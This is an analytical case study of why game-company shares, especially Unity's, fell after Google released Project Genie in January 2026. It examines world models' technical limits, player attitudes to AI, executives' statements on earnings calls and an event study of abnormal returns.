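Becker was already recommending Unity's shares when they fell, so reversing that recommendation would have been awkward. But readers can check the arguments without relying on the people who made them, and world-model researchers have since tested the most technical of them.

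### Rules and lasting state

Naavik argued that rules define a game more than its scenery does. Players spend hours learning an enemy's attack pattern or climbing a ranked ladder because the same action keeps having the same effect. Jonathan Lai, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made a similar point in mobilegamer.biz's *Unity boss Bromberg moves to calm markets*. A world model infers each frame, so neither the player nor the developer knows what will happen until it happens. Lai thought this made world models "poorly suited for traditional games".

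Conventional games use chance too, but their designers choose the odds. A designer can make a treasure chest contain a rare sword one time in a hundred, and change that number if players complain. No designer chooses how often Genie 3 will draw a door where there used to be a wall.

A game also has to keep track of what players have done. Suppose a player crashes a car into a wall, drives off in another car and returns ten minutes later. In a game engine, the crash changes the first car's entry in the stored record. The entry might be ten numbers giving the car's position, angle and damage, which take up about 40 bytes. It stays the same unless a rule changes it, such as one that sends a tow truck. When the player returns, the engine reads the entry and draws the wreck.

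A world model that works like Genie 3 has to predict the wreck from the frames it has retained. Genie 3's visual memory covers roughly the last minute, so ten minutes later the crash is no longer in it. The model can only draw what is likely to be beside a wall on such a street, which might be an undamaged car or nothing at all.

Keeping every frame of ten minutes of 720p video would take about 40 gigabytes before compression. World models compress their frames, so they would need far less, but the amount grows with every frame while the car's entry stays the same size. Tim Sweeney, the chief executive of Epic Games, complained on X that world models keep their memory in "an inefficient and expensive format".

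A longer memory would also not be enough if the car were on fire when the player left. Ten minutes later it should have burnt out, although no frame showed that happening. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used 9,600 videos to test whether 23 AI video generators could account for changes that happen off screen. In one test, a cat on a bedroom floor is about to jump onto the bed when the camera turns away. When the camera turns back, the cat should be on the bed. The models tended to resume the scene where the camera had left it. They did worst with things that change without moving, as a burning car does.

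Larger models were not reliably better. Lu and colleagues compared two versions of a model called Wan, and the one with about eleven times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) scored slightly lower on the state of returning objects, at 0.62 against 0.66.

The player might also return by a different road and see the wreck from a new side. A game engine can draw it from any angle. *SceneMemBench* (Si, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight world models, including Genie 3, could redraw a scene after the camera had moved away. The models generally did worse from a new angle than from one they had already shown. The runs lasted a minute at most, compared with ten minutes in the car example.

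*MemoBench* (2026) used 360 clips to test how models handle objects that leave the view and come back. No model scored above 0.6 for making the objects reappear. Some models had earned good marks for consistency by barely moving the camera. *MemoBench* concluded that developers will have to build memory into these models deliberately, because the models do not learn it from being trained to follow camera movements.

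These results support the analysts on the technical point. *From Pixels to States* (2026), which examines world models as possible game engines, even uses the conventional engine as its standard.

### Franchises, players and live operation

The commercial argument is that building a world is only a small part of what game companies are paid for. Barchart reported that Becker defended Unity on these grounds, saying investors had overlooked the sophistication of its engine, which already included AI tools, and its ability to manage a mobile game's whole life in one system. Dolphin Research pointed out that a studio can build a game once in Unity and release it on many devices, with simpler graphics on cheap phones and richer ones on powerful machines. Genie runs mostly in the cloud, so it depends heavily on the player's internet connection.

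Marok wrote that Take-Two's value lay less in "can you create a game" than in "can you ship this game to massive audiences". That takes cinematic quality, gameplay that behaves the same way every time, live services (the updates and events that keep people playing for years), and a way to earn money from many people playing together. A rival who generated a perfect copy of the city in *Grand Theft Auto V* would still lack its players and the right to use its name.

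Joost van Dreunen, the New York University teacher who had spoken to Reuters, argued that content decides who wins in creative industries and "infrastructure doesn't". The main example in van Dreunen's *Engine failure* is Ubisoft, which employs 17,000 people and has built one historical city after another, but still struggles to make worlds that hold players' interest. Van Dreunen saw little reason to expect someone typing a prompt to do what Ubisoft struggles to do with all its artists.

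The example also counts against part of the commercial argument. Ubisoft owns *Assassin's Creed*, one of the best-known series in games, but it still laid off staff and cancelled projects in January. A franchise gives a publisher an advantage over newcomers, but the publisher can still fail to make good use of it.

The argument that investors misjudged Roblox rests on its players. Robert Coolbrith of Evercore ISI had said that investors who sold were overlooking social and network effects, and Alicia Reese, an analyst at Wedbush, also thought existing platforms were well placed to compete. Naavik suggested that Roblox might eventually offer world models to its creators as tools. Eric Kress, a games consultant quoted by PocketGamer.biz, however, thought AI-generated games might "possibly" disrupt platforms like Roblox, but ruled out their replacing big-budget series such as *Call of Duty*.

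Kress also doubted that Google would persevere, given the failure of Stadia, its game-streaming service. Naavik thought Google was unlikely to want the engine business, which is small, slow to win customers and not very profitable. Both may be right about Google, but other companies are also building world models.

The commercial argument fits Take-Two best. It fits Unity worst, because Unity has no famous games or community of players to protect it. If van Dreunen is right that content matters more than infrastructure, that counts against Unity, which sells infrastructure. Unity has to rely on the advantages that Becker and Dolphin Research described, which are mainly conveniences for developers that another supplier could eventually offer.

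### Full stores and hostile players

Van Dreunen thought it unlikely that everyone would be playing in a world of their own within a few years, though he expected readers to object that falling prices would bring this about. He argued that people want to make choices only when choosing is fun, and would rather have a professional make something good. As examples, he pointed to viewers who tire of picking a film from a dozen streaming services and customers who showed little interest when shoe companies let them design their own trainers.

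Roblox is a partial counterexample, since it is very popular and its users make most of its games. Its players evidently don't insist on games by professional developers. But most of them play in worlds someone else made, as van Dreunen would predict.

Game stores already hold far more games than anyone could play. *Is building games faster really better* (2026), a post on the forum of the Godot engine, uses SteamDB data to count new games on Steam, the largest shop for PC games. Annual releases grew by roughly 1,000 to 1,800 a year from 2019 to 2023, then by 4,487 in 2024 and 2,921 in 2025. The post attributes the jump to AI, though the figures cannot prove this. It also found that most of the jump came from "limited games", which have not yet sold enough to unlock all of Steam's features.

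Naavik pointed out that tools such as Astrocade and Bitmagic could already make complete games from a prompt, with rules and progression, and that none of the hundreds of games made this way had become a hit. This is useful evidence because these tools are not world models and do not share Genie 3's technical weaknesses. But hundreds of games is a small sample in a business where most conventional games also fail.

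Many players also say they dislike AI-made content. Quantic Foundry (2025), a firm that studies why people play games, surveyed 1,799 players in the last three months of 2025. Of these, 85% had a negative view of generative AI in games, and 63% chose the most negative option. Players aged 13 to 17 were the most hostile, with only 3% in favour. Attitudes seem to have hardened since 2024, when 46% objected to AI-generated quests and dialogue. In the new survey, which covered the two separately, 77% objected to the quests and 83% to the dialogue. Participation was voluntary, so the survey may have attracted people with strong opinions.

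Questions about buying produced milder answers. In *What do Steam fans really think about AI in games*, Carless reported a survey of about 3,800 committed Steam users in the summer of 2026. When asked about buying games that disclosed some use of AI, 43% had no big problem with it, 26% were neutral and 31% viewed it negatively. Only some of that 31% said they would refuse to buy. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so they do not show that opinion softened. But they do suggest that many more players dislike AI in games than boycott it.

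Sales would be better evidence than opinions, and the number of reviews a game receives is a rough guide to its sales. PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam* reported that Ross Burton of Game Oracle compared 9,879 games released on Steam between January and October 2025. After allowing for the publisher, the developer's experience and the type of game, Burton found that games disclosing AI use had about 53% fewer reviews. To explain the gap, another factor would have to raise the odds of using AI 2.7 times and separately reduce reviews by 22%, which a very small budget might do.

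The evidence from individual games is mixed. In December 2025 the publisher Running With Scissors cancelled a game after players objected to AI-generated graphics in its trailer, and the Indie Game Awards took back the top prize from *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* because it had launched with some AI-generated textures. Bloomberg's *AI Mistakes Are Infuriating Gamers as Developers Seek Savings* (2026) described PC players as "obstinately hostile" to AI, but it also called *Arc Raiders* a smash hit, even though the game's developer had been caught up in the same backlash. *Crimson Desert* sold millions of copies after using AI-generated placeholder art.

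All of this evidence concerns conventional games with some AI-made parts. Someone who resents an AI-made texture in a game they have paid for might still enjoy exploring a generated world. The hostility is also a problem for established publishers that hope to save money with AI. Burton found the largest penalty among the more accomplished developers and no penalty for low-quality games.

### Who would lose

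The commentators who thought investors had overreacted disagreed about which companies a better tool would hurt. Poniatowski's views on this come from ChannelNews' *AI Hype Hits Gaming Stocks, But Experts Say Risk Overstated*.

| | Least at risk | Most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Poniatowski | Large studios with established franchises, which would benefit most from the tools | Small studios, which would face competition from people making games alone with AI |
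| Van Dreunen | Studios with strong franchises, player networks and creative talent | Studios whose main advantage is technical skill |
| Kress | Big-budget series | Possibly platforms such as Roblox |
| Dolphin Research | Engines, for complex games and for release on many devices | Unity, in simple single-player games |

Van Dreunen reasoned that many studios had relied on their own software to keep competitors out, and that AI was making such software less of a barrier. A studio known mainly for technically impressive worlds would lose its advantage once anyone could generate such worlds. Studios with better ideas could spend the savings on writing and design.

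These are mostly arguments for owning Take-Two. Small mobile studios are Unity's core customers, so if Poniatowski is right about them, the same tools that help large publishers could hurt Unity. Dolphin Research thinks Genie could partly replace Unity for simple games, which is close to Svanda's warning about the "bottom tier" of Unity's developers. An investor who accepted all this could reasonably have kept Take-Two and sold Unity, and Unity's shares did fall three times as far as Take-Two's.

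But investors also sold AppLovin, which fell 17% by van Dreunen's figures. AppLovin helps games find players, which van Dreunen thought was an obvious remedy for a glut of new games. Its fall is easier to explain if investors were selling anything connected with games, as he suspected, than if they had worked out which companies Genie would hurt.

### What a better world model would change

Much of this case describes the tool as it was in January 2026. Poniatowski called the selling an overreaction "given the current usability of Project Genie", and van Dreunen listed its price and its 24 frames a second among the reasons not to worry. An investor looking many years ahead could accept all of that and still sell. In *Gaming Stocks Tanked After Project Genie. Here's Why the Market Overreacted*, the venture capital firm Founder Collective expected world models to improve as dramatically as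 AI video had over the previous few years, but thought companies like Unity would absorb them into their own tools.

Andrew Green, who runs the games company Storygrounds, granted that "the direction is right" but said traders had the timeline wrong. Green thought nobody would be able to prompt their way to good game design for "a long, long time". But a distant danger can still affect today's share price. For the imaginary company used earlier, almost two fifths of the value comes from profits more than twenty years away.

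Better models would do little to weaken the commercial argument for Take-Two, since no improvement in image quality would give a competitor the rights to *Grand Theft Auto* or its players. The argument about full stores would get stronger, because cheaper generation means more games competing for the same players. Players' hostility to AI is less dependable, because it grew quickly and could fade, and because players can only punish AI use they know about. Only 17% of the Steam users in Carless's survey believed that developers fully disclosed their use of AI in art and sound.

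Naavik also conceded that world models might produce a new kind of interactive entertainment, which people would find and watch much as they do online video. This weakens the "category error" argument, because a new medium could take up time that people now spend on games like *Toon Blast* without replacing games or even resembling them.

The technical argument holds for models that only predict frames. *AnyGameRenderer* (2026) notes that longer memory reduces drift but still does not let a designer specify an exact number of enemies or a rule that holds for minutes at a time. Researchers have therefore started to keep the rules and the state outside the video model. *GameDirector* (2026) uses separate software to enforce the rules and track state such as a character's health, while the video model draws the result. It reports over 98.5% fidelity to the game's mechanics, far better than models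 that do everything at once. That is still much less reliable than a game engine. A system that applied each rule correctly 98.5% of the time would get through 50 events without a mistake only 47% of the time.

*Matrix-Game 4.0* (2026) uses a real game engine as a "referee" that keeps the state and applies the rules in code, including for objects that are out of view. The engine also sends the video model a rough sketch of each scene to turn into realistic pictures. The wrecked car would still be there after ten minutes, because the engine would have stored it. This supports Marok's claim that engines are not obsolete. It is less reassuring for Unity, because an engine that only has to track the state, apply the rules and draw sketches does much less than the one Unity sells, and a studio might manage with a free one.

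*PlayGen2* (2026) removes more of the conventional engine. Its world model keeps a permanent 3D record of the landscape, with a separate entry for each character or object, even for places it is not currently processing. A wreck could therefore persist. But the model learned how its world behaves from examples recorded in a game engine, and it predicts what happens next instead of following written rules, so it could still get the next crash wrong.

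AI that writes ordinary game code may be a bigger threat to Unity than Genie is. After the fall, the broker Benchmark, which rated Unity's shares "Hold", warned that AI could threaten the existence of Unity's engine business because new AI-based platforms might bypass traditional engines, Barchart reported. Astrocade and Bitmagic already make games from prompts without a world model. Games' need for consistent rules would not protect Unity from such tools, because code written by an AI can be as deterministic as code written by a person.

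## What the companies told investors in February

Take-Two, Roblox and Unity all published quarterly results within two weeks of the fall. On their earnings calls, executives at all three described world models as useful to their business. Roblox and Unity shares then moved in line with the companies' forecasts, while Take-Two's fell even though it had raised its forecast.

| | Take-Two | Roblox | Unity |
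|---|---|---|---|
| Results published | 3 February, after the close | 5 February, after the close | 11 February, before the opening |
| Forecast | Raised for the year to March | Above expectations for 2026 | Below expectations for the first quarter |
| Last close before the results | $212.17 | about $60.56 | $29.06 |
| Share price afterwards | −5.4% by the next close | +23% in late trading, +8.5% the next morning | −26% to nearly −30% during the day |

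### Take-Two

Doug Creutz of the investment bank TD Cowen asked the first question on Take-Two's call, which was whether the market had judged the threat from AI correctly. Strauss Zelnick, the chief executive, replied, "I have to admit, I'm a little confused," according to the transcript in MarketBeat's *Take-Two Interactive Software Q3 2026 Earnings Report* (2026). He argued that people had always made games with computers, and said Take-Two had hundreds of AI trials and projects under way. In an interview with The Game Business, he called Google's release "an opportunity, not a problem". Calling it an opportunity doesn't address the worry that AI would cut rivals' costs too.

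Andrew Marok of Raymond James then asked what Genie could and could not do, because investors had been sending his firm many questions about world models and game engines. His account is better evidence of what investors were thinking about than the first press reports, though those reports had already been linking the fall to Google for four days.

Karl Slatoff, Take-Two's president, declined to discuss the technology in detail but said that "Genie is not a game engine". He said it looked more like interactive video, and that creating a world was only a very small part of making a game. He is right that Genie is not a game engine, since Genie 3 keeps no stored record of objects and rules. Slatoff also said that AI could not capture a game's storyline, emotional connection or mission structure. That is a much bolder claim about AI in general, and a popular game with an AI-written story would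 count against it. Zelnick made a similarly bold claim in the interview, saying that AI tools would never become entertainment in themselves.

Take-Two's net bookings for the last three months of 2025 were $1.76 billion, compared with its forecast of at most $1.6 billion. Spending inside its games rose 23%, compared with a forecast of 8%. The company raised its forecast for the year ending in March to between $6.65 billion and $6.7 billion, about $725 million more than it had first predicted in May 2025.

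Take-Two's shares still fell 9%, from a close of $212.17 just before the results to $193.24 two days later, according to Stock Alarm's *Take-Two Interactive Software, Inc* (2026). The lowest close of the month was $190.36 on 12 February, 20% below the price on the day Google released Project Genie. By 2 March the shares had risen to $213.88.

Good results could not have settled the argument about AI, because that argument concerns profits many years away. For the imaginary company used earlier, doubling next year's profit and leaving every later year unchanged would raise the share price by only 4.5%. A strong Christmas for *Toon Blast* is little guide to the competition Take-Two will face in 2035. Investors also had more ordinary reasons to sell. Take-Two forecast net bookings of $1.51 billion to $1.56 billion for January to March, less than the $1.58 billion of a year earlier, and software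 shares in general were falling that week. So the fall after the results does not prove that investors had weighed Slatoff's argument and rejected it. But it makes it unlikely that they had sold on 30 January merely because they underrated Take-Two's current business, since the results would then have led some of them to buy again.

Executives who think the market has undervalued their company can use its cash to buy back shares. Zelnick said on the call that Take-Two does this when its shares are at "deep value", and that it last did so at about $158. Asked how the company would use its growing cash, he ranked buybacks third, after spending on its own games and on acquisitions, and did not suggest that the shares were cheap enough at $212.

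### Roblox

Roblox's shares closed at about $60.56 on 5 February, 20% below their price before the first fall. That evening the company reported that quarterly bookings, which count players' spending in full at the time instead of spreading it over later periods, had risen 63% to $2.2 billion. It still made a net loss of $318 million, according to Quartr's *Roblox (RBLX) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026). It forecast that bookings would grow 22% to 26% in 2026, without assuming another hit as big as *Grow a Garden*, one of its most popular games of 2025.

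That was more than Wall Street had expected, and the shares jumped about 23% in after-hours trading, according to Reuters' *Roblox forecasts strong annual bookings as gaming platform momentum grows; shares jump* (2026). Most of the gain had gone by the next morning. Orozco's *Roblox Stock Bounces Off Q4 Losses with Key User Metrics* (2026) reported that the shares were up 8.5% at $65.71 and that seven brokerages had cut their price targets. The shares closed at $68.99 on 11 February, according to AlphaQuery's *Roblox Corporation (RBLX)* (2026), which was above the close on 30 January but still about 9% below the price on the 29th.

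David Baszucki, Roblox's founder and chief executive, gave investors a more technical answer than Take-Two's executives had. In S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Roblox Q4 and Full Year 2025 Financial Results Transcript* (2026), he says that much current work on world models operates in "video latent space", a compressed form of video, whereas Roblox synchronises a 3D world between many players. If ten people entered a room, a model like Genie 3 would have to produce ten videos that consistently showed who was holding a key, while Roblox's servers send every player the same record of who has it. Google's own researchers considered shared worlds an unsolved problem, which supported Baszucki's argument, at least for the time being.

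Roblox was also developing its own world model, which it had shown on X the day before the call. Baszucki thought creators might use it to walk through a place and "paint" it as they went. Roblox trains its models on data from its 3D worlds as well as on video. That could be an advantage, because the 3D data can record, for example, that a door is locked, which a model trained only on video has to infer.

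Roblox had launched another tool that week, called 4D Generation. It makes 3D objects with behaviour, the "fourth dimension", so a car has wheels that turn and a player can drive it. An ordinary 3D generator might make only the car's shape. Players can make these working objects from a prompt during a game. Roblox can hardly have developed the tool in the week since Google released Project Genie, though Sherwood News wrote that Roblox "appeared to answer" Project Genie with it. The tool also does a different job from Project Genie, since it adds working objects to a world that the engine already stores.

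Matthew Cost of Morgan Stanley asked what protected Roblox from other companies' AI. Baszucki preferred to "flip" the question and talked about Roblox expanding from games into other entertainment. He was more specific on the television channel CNBC. According to mobilegamer.biz's *Roblox hypes AI content generation and older player potential after strong financials*, he predicted there that people would be able to "vibe code the next Grow A Garden over the weekend", meaning that they would make a hit game by telling an AI what they wanted. He dismissed the idea that AI coding tools threatened Roblox.

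These two statements are consistent only if Roblox's advantage is its players. If one person can make a hit in a weekend, the ability to build games no longer keeps competitors out, and a creator could use another company's tool just as well. Roblox would still have 144 million daily users to offer that creator.

### Unity's plan for world models

Matthew Bromberg, Unity's chief executive, had answered Project Genie first, in a post on X and LinkedIn after the fall on 30 January. He argued that world models would supply material for Unity's engine, according to mobilegamer.biz, and he repeated the argument on the results call of 11 February. Put together from the post and a transcript of the call published by the financial data site Equibles, the process would work roughly like this:

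1. A developer describes a place, and a world model generates a short video of it.
2. Unity's AI tools turn the video into 3D objects with shapes and surfaces.
3. The developer brings the objects into the engine and gives them rules, such as how much a crate weighs or what opens a door.
4. The developer adds multiplayer connections, payments and later updates. Unity's runtime, the part of the engine that goes out with the finished game, then runs it on phones, consoles and PCs.

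Unity already sells what developers need for the last two steps. The second step is the difficult one. A video shows only the surfaces that faced the camera, so software would have to work out what the back of the crate looks like, and where the crate ends and the floor begins. Bromberg did not explain how Unity would do this. His post said, in the present tense, that the output of world models is "ingested" by the engine. In his prepared remarks on 11 February, which appear in Benzinga's *Unity Software Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), he used the future tense: "We'll transform these new assets".

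Bromberg also stressed that Unity's engine "is not an asset generator and it never has been". That is fair, because artists mostly make their 3D models in other programs and import them. But if world models one day produce objects that Unity can load, Unreal Engine and Godot can probably load them too. Bromberg's argument is therefore a better reason to think that game engines will survive than to think that developers will pay for Unity's.

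Tim Sweeney of Epic Games also expected engines to survive. Epic isn't publicly listed, so he had no share price to defend, but it sells the main rival to Unity's engine. He predicted "constant leapfrogging" between AI built around engines and AI built around world models until the two merged, combining the AI's broad knowledge of how things look and sound with the engine's ability to keep data consistent. Sweeney conceded more than Bromberg or Slatoff, since leapfrogging implies that world models will sometimes be ahead.

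Bromberg also said that Unity would show a test version of a new AI tool at the Game Developers Conference in March. The tool would let developers "prompt full casual games into existence with natural language only", then finish them in Unity's engine. It would combine the best models from AI laboratories with Unity's knowledge of the developer's project, and Bromberg expected it to do better than general-purpose models alone.

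This promise is hard to reconcile with the claim that investors had nothing to fear. It suggests that people like Svanda, who expected makers of simple mobile games to turn to AI, were right about which customers would want such tools. Whether those customers would get them from Unity remained in dispute.

Clark Lampen of the brokerage BTIG asked how Unity would charge if AI brought in tens of millions of new creators. Bromberg replied that Unity was not "dug in" on charging per seat and could charge for AI by usage, including to the roughly 90% of users who pay nothing today. He added that, because of the advertising and payments businesses, "mostly we just want more people to use the engine". That is a sensible answer to the fear that studios will need fewer seats, but it is less comforting for a shareholder who thinks the tools are worth a third or more of the company, because it implies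 that Unity sees the engine partly as a way to find advertising customers.

### Unity's second fall

Unity's shares kept falling after Bromberg's post and closed at $23.21 on 5 February, 40% below their price a week earlier, according to Stock Alarm's *Unity Software Inc* (2026). They recovered to $29.06 by 10 February, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Unity shares approach all-time low after falling 91% since November 2021* (2026). That was four cents below the 30 January close, so the shares had regained almost all of their February losses but none of what they lost on 30 January.

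Unity's results came out the next morning. Revenue for the last quarter of 2025 was $503 million, about $10 million more than analysts had expected. But Unity forecast less than they expected for the next quarter, with revenue of $480 million to $490 million rather than $492 million, and adjusted EBITDA of $105 million to $110 million rather than $116.9 million. The shares were down 24% before the market opened, according to Tiger Newspress' *Unity Software Stock Had Already Been Hammered by AI Fears* (2026). Headlines collected in Alpha Spread's *Unity Software Shares Drop Nearly 30% After Weak Outlook* gave the fall as 26% (Barron's) and nearly 30% (Reuters). By 17 February the price was $18.36.

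Unity's advertising forecast was one disappointment. The company expected revenue from Vector, the AI system that chooses which advertisements to show players, to grow by 10%, or about $19 million, but it expected total advertising revenue to stay flat. Bromberg blamed ironSource, an older advertising network that Unity was letting shrink. Unity's figures only partly support this. IronSource brought in about $37 million in the last quarter of 2025, and Unity expected it to make up less than 6% of revenue in the next quarter, or at most about $29 million. A drop to $29 million would offset only about $8 million of Vector's growth. Unless ironSource shrank much faster, revenue from other parts of the advertising business would have to fall too.

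Unity's forecast for its tools business, Create, was also weak. If advertising revenue stayed at $338 million, Create's revenue would fall from $165 million to between $142 million and $152 million. Unity said Create would grow by more than 10% year on year, but that figure excluded revenue it classed as "non-strategic".

Project Genie can't have had much effect on these numbers, because it was only two weeks old and few of Create's subscribers could have left so soon. Three of the nine analysts who spoke on the call raised Genie, but most asked about advertising. Benzinga's *What's Going On With Unity Stock Friday?* (2026) reported that analysts had hoped for 20% growth at Vector and got 15%. Alec Brondolo of Wells Fargo asked about competition from Meta. Bromberg, who had used LinkedIn to calm investors about eleven days earlier, traced that worry to a LinkedIn post and cautioned investors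 against overreacting to such things.

The midpoints of the forecast ranges were only about 1% below expectations for revenue and 8% below for profit. That seems a small reason for the company to lose more than a quarter of its value, unless investors took it as a sign of years of slower growth. Barron's wrote that the outlook had intensified worries about AI, which is plausible. But the shares were still expensive, at about 31 times the previous year's adjusted EBITDA, so they could have fallen a long way on the forecast alone.

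Between 29 January and 17 February, Unity's share price fell by $20.04, or 52%. It fell by $9.34 before the results and by $10.70 afterwards. Even if Project Genie caused all of the earlier fall, more than half of the total came after a forecast that was disappointing for other reasons.

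## Whether Project Genie caused the fall

Unity's second fall followed a disappointing forecast, when investors were already nervous about AI. The first fall may also have had more than one cause. Reuters and other outlets blamed Project Genie, but they inferred this from the order of events, and software shares had been falling for weeks before 30 January.

Whether Project Genie set off the fall is a separate question from whether it alone explains the fall's size. Someone can think that Unity would not have lost 24% that Friday without Google's release, and also that Unity would have fallen less after the same release in a calmer month, because the mood of the market made the fall so large.

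### The wider sell-off

Investors had been selling software shares since the start of the year because they feared that AI would do the work customers pay software companies for. Semafor's *Claude’s new AI agent pushes down software stocks* (2026) reported that shares in companies that sell software by subscription had fallen 15% by 18 January. It attributed the fall to Claude Cowork, an office assistant from the AI company Anthropic that builds small apps and organises files. Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, had just had its worst week since 2022.

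Software shares did especially badly on Thursday 29 January, the day Google released Project Genie. Microsoft fell 10% after reporting its results, mainly because it was spending heavily and its cloud business had grown more slowly than investors had hoped, according to the market diary *Weekly Wrap* (2026). ServiceNow, another large software company, also fell 10%, even though its earnings beat expectations. IGV, a fund of US software shares, fell 4.9% to its lowest price since late April. The following week, Svanda wrote that the fund had lost more than 17% in a month and suggested that some of this weakness was "simply filtering down into the gaming sector".

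The selling then spread. On 2 February Anthropic announced a plug-in that helps users review contracts and draft non-disclosure agreements, and technology shares lost $285 billion of market value within 24 hours, according to Fortune (2026). Levine (2026), in the Bloomberg column *Matt Levine's Money Stuff*, called this pattern the "AI Whateverpocalypse". He illustrated it with a mock business plan in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, would build an AI application for an industry, show "some cool demos", and smirk ruefully on financial television when asked whether it would ruin existing companies. According to Sherwood News, the fall in game shares fitted this pattern, which had also reached business software, financial data and trucking.

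Sherwood News also mentioned the high price of memory chips, which was hurting hardware makers. This may account for some of the weakness in Nintendo's shares, since Nintendo makes consoles. It does little to explain the fall in Unity's and Roblox's shares, since those companies earn money from software, advertising and virtual currency.

On this view, investors in January were looking for the next industry that AI would damage, and an impressive demonstration of anything resembling a game was enough to start them selling, almost regardless of the tool's quality. Game shares may also have been vulnerable already. Joost van Dreunen told Sherwood News that investors had crowded into familiar franchises and large companies after the pandemic boom ended, so Project Genie "feels disruptive by default". Unity's shares could fall a long way because they traded at about 41 times its adjusted profit.

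It is also hard to blame a particular product because shares can fall after its release by coincidence. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) lists 65 AI model releases between early 2024 and the spring of 2026, more than one a fortnight, not counting plug-ins or demonstrations. In a month when technology shares are already falling, a journalist can find a recent AI launch to link to almost any day's losses.

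### When the selling started

Google's announcement, by Rivas and colleagues, gives a date but no time. Peters, the Verge reporter, tried the tool and described the results in a social media post at 12:38 p.m. that Thursday. Sherwood News's copy of the post doesn't give a time zone. New York had almost three and a half hours of trading left if the time was Eastern, or 22 minutes if it was Pacific. Either way, investors who paid $38.40 for Unity shares at Thursday's close could already have read about Project Genie.

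Investors in Asia had even longer to react. Tokyo opened at 7 p.m. New York time on Thursday and traded for a full session before New York opened on Friday. Capcom's shares barely moved in that session, and neither did Tencent's in Hong Kong. Capcom's fall came only on Monday. Neither company sells tools for building games, so this is weak evidence about Unity, but it suggests that the announcement alone did not alarm owners of game shares.

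By Friday many more people had seen what the tool could do. TechSpot (2026) reproduced a post from that day in which a user called TechHalla shared 15 "insane examples" and declared the start of "the era of vibe gaming". mobilegamer.biz attributed the selling to a "hype video" that came out on Friday. Asianet Newsable (2026) reported that messages about Unity on Stocktwits, a social network for small investors, rose from "low" to "high" in the 24 hours to 11:30 a.m. But Unity's shares were already falling by then, and a steep fall attracts messages whatever its cause.

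Unity also fell in stages. The loss grew from about 18% in XTB's note to 21% in Kachwala's report and 28% at its deepest, before narrowing to 24%. If investors had all understood the news at once, the price would have moved at the opening and then mostly stayed there. A slide that lasts for hours looks more like word spreading, or shareholders selling because the price was falling. The main share indices were recovering from their lows that afternoon, so the wider market was not pulling Unity down.

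Friday brought plenty of other news, which *Stock Market Update* (2026) summarised that evening:

- President Trump nominated Kevin Warsh to lead the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.
- Producer prices had risen 0.5% in December, when forecasters expected 0.2%.
- Gold fell 11% and silver 32%.
- An index of chipmakers fell 3.9%.

The first two items could have lowered Unity's share price by raising interest rates, because when rates rise, investors demand a higher return from shares whose profits lie far in the future. But the yield on ten-year US government bonds rose by only a hundredth of a percentage point. Adding that much to the required return lowers the share price of the imaginary company used earlier by 0.2%. Investors with large losses on gold and silver may have had to sell shares to raise cash, but they would probably have sold many kinds of shares, and the S&P 500 index of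 large US companies fell only 0.4%. None of the four items was specific to games.

### How much the market explains

Economists measure the effect of a piece of news on a share with an event study. They first work out how the share normally moves with the market, then subtract that normal movement from what happened on the day. The remainder is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (alpha + beta × market return)

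Beta is the share's sensitivity to the market. A share with a beta of 2 tends to fall 2% when the market falls 1%. Alpha is the share's average return on a day when the market does not move, and it is usually close to zero. Researchers estimate both from a period before the event so that the event does not distort them. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) used about 100 trading days ending 20 days before each announcement.

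On 30 January the S&P 500 fell 29.98 points to 6,939.02, a loss of 0.43%. Assume that Unity's alpha was zero and its beta was 2, which makes it much more sensitive than the average share. Then:

−24.2% − (0 + 2 × −0.43%) ≈ −23.4%

The market explains less than one percentage point of the fall. Beta, the share's sensitivity to the market, would have to be about 56 to explain all of it, far higher than for any ordinary share. With the same beta of 2, the abnormal return was −12.3% for Roblox and −7.1% for Take-Two.

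This calculation makes the case against Project Genie look too strong, though, because the S&P 500 contains companies of every kind and the rival explanation is a sell-off in software. Comparing Unity with other software shares is a fairer test. The software fund IGV fell 7.6% over the week and 4.9% on Thursday, which leaves a loss of about 2.8% for the other four days together. If the fund was flat from Monday to Wednesday, all of that loss came on Friday. If it rose by 2.8% over those three days, as the technology sector did, it lost about 5.5% on Friday.

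| Benchmark | Its move on Friday | Expected move in Unity, with a beta of 2 | Unity's abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −0.4% | −0.9% | −23.4% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −0.9% | −1.9% | −22.3% |
| IGV, if flat from Monday to Wednesday | −2.8% | −5.6% | −18.6% |
| IGV, if it rose with the technology sector | −5.5% | −10.9% | −13.3% |

The last row deliberately assumes a 5.5% fall in software, which would have been remarkable on Friday, when Microsoft fell only 0.7% and the technology sector 1.3%. Even so, more than half of Unity's loss remains unexplained. The beta of 2 is also an assumption, and a higher beta would leave less of the loss unexplained.

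The significance of an abnormal return depends on how much the share usually moves. If Unity's unexplained daily moves had a standard deviation of 4%, which is typical for a volatile share, then −23.4% would be almost six standard deviations from normal and −13.3% more than three. Extreme days are much more common than a bell curve predicts, and Unity had another only eight trading days later, when it published its results. The results were an obvious cause of that move, and an event study of 30 January shows that the move that day must also have had a cause, but cannot identify it.

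Subtracting the software fund's fall could also remove some of Project Genie's own effect. If Google's release made investors more worried about software companies in general, Project Genie caused part of the fund's fall.

### Which companies fell most

If investors were reacting to Project Genie's ability to build worlds, the companies that depend most on selling world-building tools should have lost the most. The losses should follow a different order if investors were selling technology shares indiscriminately.

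| Company | Connection with building game worlds | Fall on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Unity | Sells the tools | 24% |
| AppLovin | Sells advertising to companies that make games | 17% |
| Roblox | Runs a platform where users build games | 13% |
| CD Projekt | Makes its own games | About 8% |
| Take-Two | Makes its own games | 8% |
| Nintendo | Makes consoles and its own games | Just under 5% |

If AppLovin is excluded, Unity and Roblox, which supply the means to build games, fell further than all three publishers, as one would expect if Project Genie caused the fall. This is only suggestive, because chance alone would put those two at the top of a list of five one time in ten. Unity may also have fallen further than Take-Two because its price swings more. In February, Unity lost over a quarter of its value after its results, while Take-Two lost about 5%.

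Project Genie does not easily explain why AppLovin's shares fell further than Roblox's. AppLovin had sold its games business in 2025 and does not make a game engine, and van Dreunen thought a glut of new games should help it.

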